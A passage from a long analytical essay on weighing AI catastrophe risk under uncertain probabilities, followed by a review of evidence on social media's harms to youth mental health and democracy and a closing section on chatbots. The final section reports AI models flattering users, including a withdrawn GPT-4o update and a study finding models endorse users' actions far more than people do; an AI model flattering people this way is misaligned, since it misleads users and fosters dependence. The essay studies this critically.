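A decision-maker often needs only a rough probability. A commenter on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends asking first at what probability the decision would change, and only then how likely the disaster is. In Jones's baseline case, the first dollar spent on AI safety buys about three dollars' worth of risk reduction when the ten-year extinction risk is 1%, so it pays for itself at any risk above about 0.33%. Hubinger and Nanda can disagree about how far above 10% the risk is and still agree on spending that dollar, though LeCun would presumably refuse.

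The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) takes a similar approach. Most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

Decisions that weigh a large gain against extinction are harder. Jones's 29% limit on the extinction risk worth accepting for longer lives divides the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey. About three-quarters put the risk below 25%, so by his rule they should accept the gamble. But 26% put it at 25% or more, and those above 29% should refuse. People can work back from a decision to find what they would have to agree on and still disagree about it.

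### Resilience

For governments that can't trust the probability estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" (quoted at AI Snake Oil) and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call the aim resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them.

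A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from a cyberattack by an AI, a criminal gang or a teenager without knowing how probable each one is. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of them would then affect everybody, and fewer people could use AI for defence.

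Many of these measures are cheap enough that supporters of either view could accept them, but the probabilities still matter for costlier ones. A health minister who can afford offline records for every hospital or a reserve of vaccine factories, but not both, has to judge which disaster is more likely. Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also doubted that practical measures would be enough, giving each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with those measures in place.

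Resilience is useful when people can repair what the benefits of AI depend on, such as banks and hospitals. Nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience can lower the chance of it only by stopping a smaller disaster from growing.

### Maximin

Philosophers and economists have also looked for rules that need no probabilities at all. The best known is maximin, the rule that Ready and Bishop tested on endangered species, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In this invented example, today's welfare counts as 100:

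| Option | AI stays under control | AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Build quickly | 150 | 0 |
| Build with defences | 130 | 70 |
| Don't build | 100 | 100 |

A society that follows maximin won't build, because its worst outcome is then 100, compared with 70 if it builds with defences and 0 if it builds quickly. If the chance of losing control is 10%, expected value favours building quickly, which is worth 0.9 × 150 = 135. Building with defences is worth (0.9 × 130) + (0.1 × 70) = 124, and not building is worth 100.

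Suppose that estimates of the risk run from 1% to 40%. Building with defences is better than not building throughout that range, and better than building quickly when the risk is above about 22%, so it is the kind of option that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But if an AI that escaped control would kill everyone despite the defences, the 70 becomes 0, and building with defences is never better than building quickly.

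An obvious weakness of maximin is that it would give the same answer if the chance of losing control were one in a billion, or if success would make people a thousand times better off. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet three conditions he takes from John Rawls: the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that only realistic threats count, so that nobody can block a project by imagining an absurd disaster.

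If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI meets the condition about probabilities in Gardiner's rule. It is less clear that AI meets the condition about gains. If Jones is right that utility has a ceiling, people like the average American have fairly little to gain from more money. But a person with an incurable cancer has much to gain from a cure, and people in poor countries may have much to gain from growth. Gardiner's rule could therefore justify refusing to risk humanity for higher consumption, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse that risk for longer lives.

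Sceptics also deny that the threat is realistic. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, says that assembling a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that an attempt would probably fail. His argument gives reason to think one route to extinction is less likely, but it doesn't rule out every route. Anyone who applies Gardiner's test has to decide how improbable a threat can be and still count as realistic, which requires at least a rough estimate of its probability.

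### Sunstein's objection and his alternative

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. Regulation creates risks too, he says, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids regulating as well as not regulating, just as strict precaution ruled out both reactors and coal.

Sunstein also explains why people rarely notice this. They pay attention to dangers that come easily to mind and overlook the ones their precautions create. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and many assume that nature is benign. Someone who has just watched a film about a killer robot may demand a halt to AI without thinking about the diseases it might cure. The bias can also favor AI, since a cancer patient may find a cure much easier to picture than a loss of control over AI.

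Still, Sunstein argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007) that governments should take precautions against worst cases, because people often underestimate the expected loss from a very bad but improbable outcome. Politicians also tend to delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits are decades away. In its mildest form, his principle only requires officials to calculate expected value properly. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as householders pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Where nobody can assign probabilities, he is willing to consider eliminating the worst case, provided that doing so isn't itself ruinous.

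In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein later calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive in a few circumstances, including when officials can't assign probabilities. He warns that some technologies also offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", which is a reason for caution about regulating them. AI has both a worst case and a possible miracle, and Sunstein gives no formula for weighing one against the other. His principle is more useful for AI safety research, which reduces the danger without giving up the miracle, than for deciding whether to ban AI.

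### The dismal theorem

Unreliable probabilities make expected values hard to calculate. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty could cause a worse problem by leaving an expected loss with no finite value. He set out this "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

He begins with how little we know about extremes. If a quantity follows a bell curve whose mean and spread we know exactly, a value at least five standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 3.5 million cases. If we have to estimate both from only five observations, the true spread may be much wider than our estimate, and the chance of a value that far out is about 1 in 200. Such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls slowly as they get larger.

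Weitzman then considers how much more an extra dollar is worth after a disaster. If γ is 2, it is worth 100 times as much as today when consumption has fallen to a tenth of its current level, and 10,000 times as much when consumption has fallen to a hundredth.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. To find how much an extra dollar in the future is worth today, we multiply each probability by the dollar's value in that disaster and add the results. The first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the second is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, the third is 100, and the total grows without limit. If each disaster were instead a thousand times rarer than the one before, the terms would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and would add up to about 1.11. The theorem implies that when very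 bad outcomes are not rare enough, society should in principle give up any amount of present consumption to secure a little for the future.

Weitzman thought the result showed that a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on assumptions about the worst outcomes, for which there is hardly any evidence. He didn't recommend spending everything on the climate.

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Besides a fat tail, it requires a utility function in which losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. A society with those preferences would pay almost anything to remove a minuscule chance of ruin, which real societies don't do. He also expected people to learn, so they could cut emissions faster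 if the climate turned out to be more dangerous than they had thought.

This second reply is less reassuring about AI, because an AI disaster might happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Among the experts and superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others thought fast progress would leave governments too little time.

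The economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the infinity disappears once we put any upper limit on how bad a disaster can be. A thin-tailed risk can then sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Pandemics and nuclear war may also have fat tails, like climate change, and a society can't spend its whole income on each of them.

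Jones's model shows how much the limit matters. When γ is 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Utility drops below zero if consumption is less than a seventh of today's level, and keeps falling without limit as consumption approaches zero, whereas extinction has a utility of zero. The infinite losses in this model would therefore come from survivors living in terrible poverty. If extinction is the worst that can happen, a 10% chance of it lowers expected utility by 0.6 units a year at today's consumption, which is a large loss but one that a planner can weigh. The dismal theorem is therefore a poor argument for treating extinction as infinitely bad, though it gives more reason to distrust any calculation whose author has given little thought to the worst outcomes.

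### If the numbers can't be trusted

Someone who holds the weighing view can still act when every reasonable estimate supports the same action. She can pay for offline hospital records, and probably for much more safety research. But she can't claim that the balance favours building the most powerful AI quickly, or stopping, if changing the probability from 1% to 10% would reverse the answer.

The threshold view depends on the same probabilities more than its supporters usually admit. A regulator who forbids any extinction risk above 1% has to know whether a project's risk exceeds 1%. Bostrom's rule requires comparing the chance of catastrophe with AI to the chance without it, and both are uncertain. Jonas's ban on staking humanity's existence can avoid using probabilities only if any conceivable danger counts as staking it, and then Sunstein's objection applies.

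When nobody can show whether a project is safe, whether it goes ahead depends largely on who has to provide the evidence. Bengio puts the burden on those who say there is nothing to worry about, which would stop the most dangerous projects until someone had learned how to control them. Andreessen would let developers go ahead until their critics had proved their case. When the danger is extinction, there is a strong reason to put the burden on developers, because a society can later reverse a mistaken decision to wait but may not survive a mistaken decision to go ahead. That reason is weaker when people could repair the damage.

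## What social media did to its users and to democratic life

People who want developers to prove that AI is safe often cite social media, which billions of people adopted before anyone knew much about its effects. On the podcast The Great Simplification, Tristan Harris called it a "little baby AI" that only picked which posts people saw and in what order. He said this was enough to wreck democracies and create "the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime". If such a simple system did that much damage, far more capable AI could do worse.

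### The precedent as its supporters state it

In a March 2023 talk called "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI and large language models as the second, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Social media companies used AI to predict which photo or video would keep each person scrolling. Their engineers were trying to maximise engagement, roughly the time and attention that users give a platform. Harris says none of them intended the addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation, fake news and "breakdown of democracy" that followed. He also grants that social media delivered the benefits people had expected, including giving people a voice, connecting them with friends and helping small businesses find customers.

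Two weeks later, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an essay in the New York Times, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They write that "humanity lost" in this first contact, because primitive AI had increased polarisation, undermined mental health and "unraveled democracy".

According to the essay, nobody repaired the damage because politics and business had become entangled with the platforms by the time people noticed it. In the talk, Harris cites journalists who need Twitter to promote their work and 18-year-olds who "don't exist" socially without an Instagram or Snapchat account. He and Raskin therefore wanted limits on AI before societies came to depend on it in the same way.

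This history contains several claims that need different evidence. Two are that social media harmed its users, especially young ones, and that it harmed democracy. A third, that humanity "lost", implies that the harm was greater than the benefits, which could be false even if the first two claims were true. Whether AI companies share the same incentives is a separate question.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

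Unhappy people may use social media more, so comparing users with non-users reveals little about harm. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gives up social media.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 2,743 users through Facebook ads and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 61% would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a random selection of this group to deactivate and compared them with the rest of the group, who carried on as usual.

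The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and an improvement of 0.09 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 54th place, counting up from the least happy. Their views on political issues became less polarised, by about 0.16 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news, by about 0.19. After the payments stopped, they still used Facebook about a fifth less than the others did.

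Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott and a larger team ran a similar experiment with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state about 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for only one week. The gain was about 0.04 for Instagram.

WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether effects of this size matter. Many scholars would call an effect of 0.09 standard deviations trivial, but the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, replies that even a small effect could add up to substantial harm when millions or billions of young people use social media. This is true, but small benefits should be multiplied by the number of users too.

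The 2018 experiment also excluded the people who valued Facebook most, those who wanted $102 or more to quit, and its main sample excluded people who used it for 15 minutes a day or less. The results are good evidence that Facebook made moderately attached American adults slightly less happy, but we can't infer from them whether the people who wanted more money to quit would have been better or worse off without it. And each participant left while nearly all of their friends stayed, which may be very different from living in a world without Facebook.

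### The collective trap

Economists usually assume that people benefit from the products they choose, and measure the benefit by how much people would have to be paid to give the product up. By that test, social media is enormously valuable. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) argues that the test can be wrong, even for people who are perfectly rational and have excellent self-control.

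Researchers ran online experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They first asked TikTok or Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Next they described a plan to recruit two-thirds of the students at the university, and asked how much a user would need if the other participants had already been asked to deactivate for money. Finally they asked about deactivating all participating students' accounts at once, including the user's own, and let users either ask for payment or offer to pay.

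The students had a reason to answer honestly because real money could change hands. In this method, a participant states the lowest payment she would accept to deactivate and then receives a random offer. If the offer is higher than her figure, she receives that amount and has to deactivate. If she overstates her figure, she may miss an offer she would have been glad to take.

| Average value of four weeks on the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
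|---|---|---|
| When the student alone would leave | $55 | $47 |
| When the other participants have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| When all participants would leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something for this. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary for policymakers, also includes the minority of students who didn't use TikTok, which raises the average amount people would pay to be rid of it to $43.

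To see how this is possible, count a month in which TikTok doesn't exist as zero. The average user is then at −$24 in a month when she and everyone else use it. If she alone left, she would lose another $55 and be at −$79, because her friends would still be sharing jokes and making plans where she couldn't see them. So she stays, and every other user has the same reason to stay. An economist who looks only at her own choice will record that TikTok is worth $55 to her. In fact it has made her $24 worse off, and spared her an additional loss that it would itself have caused. (The −$79 is a rough figure. It combines two averages, and students elsewhere would have stayed on TikTok in any case.)

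Bursztyn and his colleagues asked people who would prefer the platforms not to exist why they still used them. The most common answer was fear of missing out, ahead of entertainment, information and addiction.

A general dislike of technology can't explain the result for TikTok. To test whether the students disliked technology companies or wanted to see less of other people's phones, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as maps, which do little harm to people who don't use them. Users valued maps less when everyone would lose them than when only they would, but the average value stayed large and positive.

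The sample is a weaker point. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who refuse to consider leaving may value the platforms more. Women were also overrepresented. Students put the chance that the campus-wide Instagram deactivation would happen at about 45%, so some may have answered carelessly. But students who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so the researchers think they may have underestimated the problem.

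The study weakens a common argument for new technology, that billions of people can't all be wrong about what is good for them. Each person may be right that using a product is her best choice and still wish the product didn't exist. A planner can still weigh benefits against risks, but she should measure the benefits by comparing a world that has the product with one that doesn't. What people pay for the product doesn't measure that difference when the product makes life harder for everyone who doesn't have it.

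It also lets companies increase demand by making life worse for non-users, which works as well as improving the product. Bursztyn and his colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone, which may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who own other phones.

### Young people's mental health

Harris's phrase "most anxious and depressed generation" describes a real change. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Researchers disagree about how much of the change social media caused.

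Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used Facebook's early history to study whether it increased depression among students. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges at different times before opening to the public in September 2006. The researchers combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a large survey of student health. Suppose that, over the same period, depression rose from 25% to 28% at colleges with Facebook and from 25% to 26% at colleges still waiting for it. Something else presumably caused the one-point rise that both groups shared, so Facebook would account for the other two points, provided the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

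One study found that the arrival of Facebook worsened an index of student mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This corresponds to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and similar traits already put them at higher risk, and these students also became more likely to begin therapy or take antidepressants. The effect grew the longer students had access to Facebook, over the roughly two and a half years of data.

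The most likely explanation is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook did more harm to students who lived off campus or were not in a fraternity or sorority, and so saw photographs of parties they had missed. It also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

One important advantage of this study over a deactivation experiment is that Facebook came to a whole campus at once, so the estimate includes its effects on people whose friends were using it. But the students used Facebook as it was 20 years ago, before it had most of the features critics now complain about, and they were older than the teenagers at the centre of the current debate. They also reported their own mental health, which people don't always do accurately.

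A small average effect can substantially increase the number of severe cases. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve, and people count as severely depressed if they score at least two standard deviations worse than average. About 2.3% of people would meet that threshold. If everyone's score worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about 2.8% would meet the same threshold, an increase of more than a fifth. Braghieri and his colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they warn that this estimate requires fairly strong assumptions.

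Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, thinks social media did far more than that. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media*, his book *The Anxious Generation* blames the rise in teenage mental illness in several countries in the early 2010s on a shift at that time from a "play-based childhood" to a "phone-based childhood". In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) first argue that social media is not reasonably safe for children. They cite surveys of teenagers, parents, teachers and clinicians, internal company documents, and several types of academic study. The harms include depression, cyberbullying and sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images. They then argue, as a separate claim, that social media contributed substantially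 to the rise in mental illness across many Western countries.

The answer about safety is easier to defend. If a stranger blackmails a 14-year-old on Instagram, she has clearly been harmed, and we don't need a statistical model to show it. A product can be unsafe for many children even if it doesn't explain any national trend.

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024). She says that its claim about digital technology rewiring children's brains and causing an epidemic of mental illness "is not supported by science", and she fears that blaming social media will distract people from the real causes. She cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between well-being and the spread of social media, and the largest long-term study of adolescent brain development in the United States, which found no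 drastic changes associated with digital technology. She also argues that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, so a link between heavy use and depression could run in the opposite direction from the one Haidt proposes.

Researchers can investigate whether social media use leads to depression, or depression to use, by questioning the same teenagers more than once. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, reviews six such studies. It contrasts his hypothesis, that earlier use predicts later depression, with the reverse, that earlier depression predicts later use. Both could be true, since a lonely girl might turn to Instagram for company and feel worse as a result. And even if use comes first, something else, such as a family crisis, might cause both the heavy use and the later depression.

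Haidt's newer arguments have critics too. The blog Replication Index objects that he infers from a two-week experiment, in which college students cut down their social media use, that clinical depression could fall by about a third. That inference assumes that the effect would last, that college students resemble younger teenagers, and that cutting down alone is like cutting down together. The blog is right to question the first two assumptions. If the third is wrong, the benefit might be larger than Haidt estimates, because someone who cuts down alone misses out on what her friends are doing.

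Both sides were invited to contribute to the *World Happiness Report 2026*, part of an annual study of well-being. In it, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of more than 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Among girls in Western Europe, those who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than those who used it for less than an hour. The gap was about half as large for girls elsewhere and for Western European boys, and close to zero for other boys. However, young people who used social media for less than an hour a day reported higher well-being than those who didn't use it at all (Wellbeing Research Centre, *World Happiness Report 2026*, 2026).

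International data fit poorly with Haidt's view of the trend. Teenagers use social media heavily almost everywhere, but young people's well-being has fallen only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In regions with roughly 90% of the world's population, young people are now happier than in 2006–2010, either in absolute terms or relative to older people. Latin America combines heavy use with high well-being among the young. The link between use and unhappiness is stronger in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, so Haidt could argue that social media does more damage in some cultures. But Helliwell and his colleagues say that this difference is too small to explain the falls there. They conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation, alongside many other causes.

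School may be one of those causes. In the UK and Ireland, the difference in life satisfaction between girls with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school is four times as large as the difference between girls with low and high social media use. Across all 47 countries, it is six times as large. These are correlations, and happy girls may find it easier to feel that they belong.

A study of 30 European countries in the same report uses local internet speeds to estimate the causal effect of internet use on happiness. Faster connections lead people to go online more and, the researchers assume, do not affect their happiness in other ways. Internet use appears strongly harmful to the youngest adults, roughly neutral for people in middle age and slightly beneficial for the oldest. It also appears beneficial for people whose peers use little social media, but harmful as use among their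 peers spreads, which fits the collective trap. However, the study measures internet use in general, not just social media.

Experts who review this research reach different conclusions. In another chapter, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent reports on adolescent mental health and found that, although the reports cited similar types of research, less than 1% of their sources overlapped. A government that relied on a single report could easily mistake its selection of studies for the overall state of the evidence.

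The evidence supports the claim that social media harms some young people, particularly heavy users and those who were already vulnerable. Researchers still disagree about whether it was the main cause of the rise in mental illness in Western countries. If Harris means that it made a whole generation anxious and depressed, his claim is too broad, because most of the world's young people have not become less happy.

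### Polarisation, knowledge and trust

To support their claim about democracy, Harari, Harris and Raskin say that Americans can no longer agree on who won elections, and they link to a poll in which 61% of Republicans still doubted that Joe Biden had won fairly in 2020. The poll is evidence of a serious problem, but not of its cause. Donald Trump said repeatedly that the election had been stolen, and people heard him on television as well as on Facebook.

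*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2023) examined 496 studies. Using digital media tended to go with more political participation and more exposure to news, both of which are usually good for democracy. It also tended to go with lower trust in institutions, more support for populists and more polarisation. The benefits were clearest in autocracies and emerging democracies, and the harms were clearest in established democracies. Most of the studies were correlational, so they can't show, for example, whether social media makes people distrust governments or attracts people who already do.

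The spread of particular platforms provides better evidence about causes, as it did for mental health. Braghieri and his colleagues cite studies finding that the expansion of the Russian network VK, and of Facebook worldwide, increased participation in protests. Other studies found that VK and Twitter increased hate crimes. Social media brings like-minded strangers together, which can help them resist a dictator or attack a minority. Calling it simply bad for democracy leaves this out, as did the optimism of the early 2010s.

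During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a series of large experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) describes one that replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with posts in chronological order for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not change significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) reports that cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 Facebook users had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

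In the 2020 deactivation experiment, leaving the platforms altogether also had close to zero effect on polarisation, turnout and belief in the legitimacy of the election. People who left did take part in less political activity, mostly because they did less online. The polarisation result conflicts with the 2018 experiment, in which deactivation reduced polarisation over political issues, but the 2020 experiment was many times larger.

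These results are evidence against the theory that ranking algorithms polarise people within a few weeks, but the more important theory is about effects over years. Suppose that, over a decade, social media rewarded angry politicians and pushed newspapers toward angrier headlines. People who left Facebook in September 2020 would still have read those newspapers and voted for those politicians, as would the people who stayed, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed the effect. Critics also pointed out that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its usual algorithm may have been worse than the one in the experiments.

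Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the posts people saw, so they did not need the company's permission. Over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign, about 1,250 users saw either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The change moved their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, but the researchers compare it to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. They did not measure whether it would last or grow with longer exposure.

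*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) studied nearly 5,000 American users for seven weeks in 2023. When users switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, their opinions became more conservative on several issues, including the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their dislike of the other party did not change. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, apparently because the algorithm had already led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after turning it off.

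This helps to explain why the 2020 experiments found so little. Their participants had already used Facebook or Instagram for years, and the experimenters tested what happened when part of that influence stopped. If an algorithm changes whom people follow and what they believe, and the change persists, switching it off for three months will have no effect even though switching it on once did. The results are therefore compatible with Facebook having polarised America over ten years, but anyone who says it did needs positive evidence, because a failure to detect an effect isn't evidence for it.

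Trust matters more than polarisation for Harris's argument, because people can disagree bitterly and still accept a court's ruling. The European study in the *World Happiness Report* found that trust in other people and in institutions had declined, most among the youngest adults and slightly older women. Internet use was associated with trust, but that is far from enough to show that social media caused the decline.

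Social media can change political opinions, increase hostility and help people organise for good or bad ends, but how much it has weakened established democracies is disputed. The claim that it "unraveled democracy" is unsupported. The United States has held several national elections since 2020, and some of the strongest evidence of political effects concerns protesters in countries that were already less democratic.

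### Whether the harm exceeded the benefits

Few of these researchers claim to have measured whether social media's benefits outweigh its harms. Braghieri and his colleagues say their results do not imply that social media makes people worse off overall, because they did not measure benefits such as keeping in touch with distant relatives. The deactivation experiments covered more outcomes but had no common measure of their value, so readers have to decide how much political knowledge is worth an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations in happiness.

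The collective trap study comes closest to weighing the benefits against the harms, because the students considered everything they cared about and stated the result in dollars. TikTok did more harm than good to its average user in the sample, and so did Instagram, by a smaller margin. But the participants were American college students who had volunteered for the study. Someone in a village who uses Facebook to sell vegetables might have given a very different answer. The students were also judging the effect on themselves, so their figures probably include little of the damage to democracy, which would fall mainly on other people.

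In the *World Happiness Report*, Cass Sunstein concludes from this study and two others that many users would be better off if the platforms didn't exist, a cautious claim that the evidence supports. One of the other two studies found that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to stop using it, which may mean that they consider it a waste of time. The other found that people who had been happier during a month without Facebook still wanted a significant sum to stay away for another month.

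The type of platform also matters. In Latin America, using platforms that mainly help people communicate is associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms with algorithmic feeds is associated with less. In the Middle East and North Africa, the most problematic platforms are those where people passively look at pictures and videos, often from influencers. A total for "social media" combines these different uses, such as a grandmother messaging her family and a teenager spending a fourth hour on TikTok, even though the teenager's TikTok use could be removed without affecting the grandmother.

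So the claim that humanity as a whole "lost" is unsupported. Even if it were true, it would be a poor example of harms destroying what the benefits depend on, because people who use social media in 2026 still enjoy antibiotics, wages and whatever they liked about social media in the first place. Social media is more useful as a precedent for weighing benefits against harms. It shows that a technology can be hugely popular while leaving many of its users worse off, and that promised benefits can arrive on schedule along with harms that nobody had taken into account.

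### Courts and age limits

Harris and his co-authors also claimed that societies could no longer do much about social media once they had become entangled with it. Recent events partly test this claim. WellBeing International reports that a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of young users. Companies found liable may have to pay damages, as Harris wanted AI developers to do. But the verdict establishes little about social media's effect on the population as a whole. In an American civil case, jurors normally decide whether the defendant more likely than not harmed the people who are suing. They can be right about one teenager without knowing whether social media raised the national rate of depression by 2%, by 50% or not at all.

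Australia went further in December 2025, raising the minimum age for ten social media platforms from 13 to 16. Denmark, France and Spain are among the countries planning similar rules. WNYC Studios' *Social Media Goes to Court* credits *The Anxious Generation* with inspiring the world's first national law to verify the age of social media users.

A national age limit can take a whole group of friends off a platform at once, which no single family can do. A mother who takes away her daughter's Instagram account cuts her off from friends who still have theirs, so mother and daughter may both prefer that she keep it. If the friends lose their accounts too, she misses much less. An age limit is therefore a natural remedy for the collective trap, although Bursztyn and his colleagues see their findings as an even stronger reason to regulate the features that penalise people for staying away. They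 also discuss taxes and voluntary agreements to quit together.

A ban also has drawbacks. A 15-year-old who spends 20 minutes a day talking to friends will lose a way to do so. In the international survey, light users reported higher well-being than non-users. That comparison can't show that light use made them happier, but it is a reason not to assume that every teenager would benefit from a ban. Teenagers may also move to platforms the law doesn't cover, or borrow an older sibling's account.

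To find out whether Australia's ban has helped teenagers, researchers would have to compare changes in the mental health of Australians under 16 with changes among slightly older Australians and among teenagers in similar countries. Passing the ban is not evidence that it works, and a large number of closed accounts would show only that companies had complied. Ten months is a short time to measure changes in mental health. The harm from Facebook at American colleges grew with exposure, so any recovery might be gradual too, and the children who gain the most may be those who are now ten and won't have an account at 13.

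The Australian law counts against the strongest version of the entanglement argument, since a democracy has withdrawn a very popular product from most of its intended users under 16. But that can take a long time. Facebook opened in February 2004, and a child born that month was 21 when the law took effect.

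## How AI could damage what its benefits depend on

Governments may have less time to respond to AI than they had with social media. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). If Harris's comparison with social media is right, AI companies will compete for people's attention, their products will spread before researchers understand the effects, and individual users won't notice the damage.

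### Flattery, companionship and advertising

GZERO Media (2025) reports Harris's claim that companies racing to build AGI need to hook as many users as they can, as fast as they can. Some chatbot behavior fits this claim. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter people excessively. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings makes a model more agreeable, even if no one intends it.

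In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who used a flattering model to discuss a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again, so a company that simply gives users what they like will tend to give them flattery. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, after users noticed the crude flattery and complained, but milder flattery that people enjoy is more likely to last.

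People could also keep coming back to chatbots for companionship, because few friends are as patient. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Odgers made the same objection to studies of depression and social media.

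Early in 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised that they would not influence its answers. Advertising gives a company a reason to prolong conversations, which is the incentive that Harris blames for the harms of social media. With a fixed monthly subscription, by contrast, the company uses less computing power if a customer gets her answer in a minute than if she chats for an hour. The advertisements are too new to show which incentive will be stronger.

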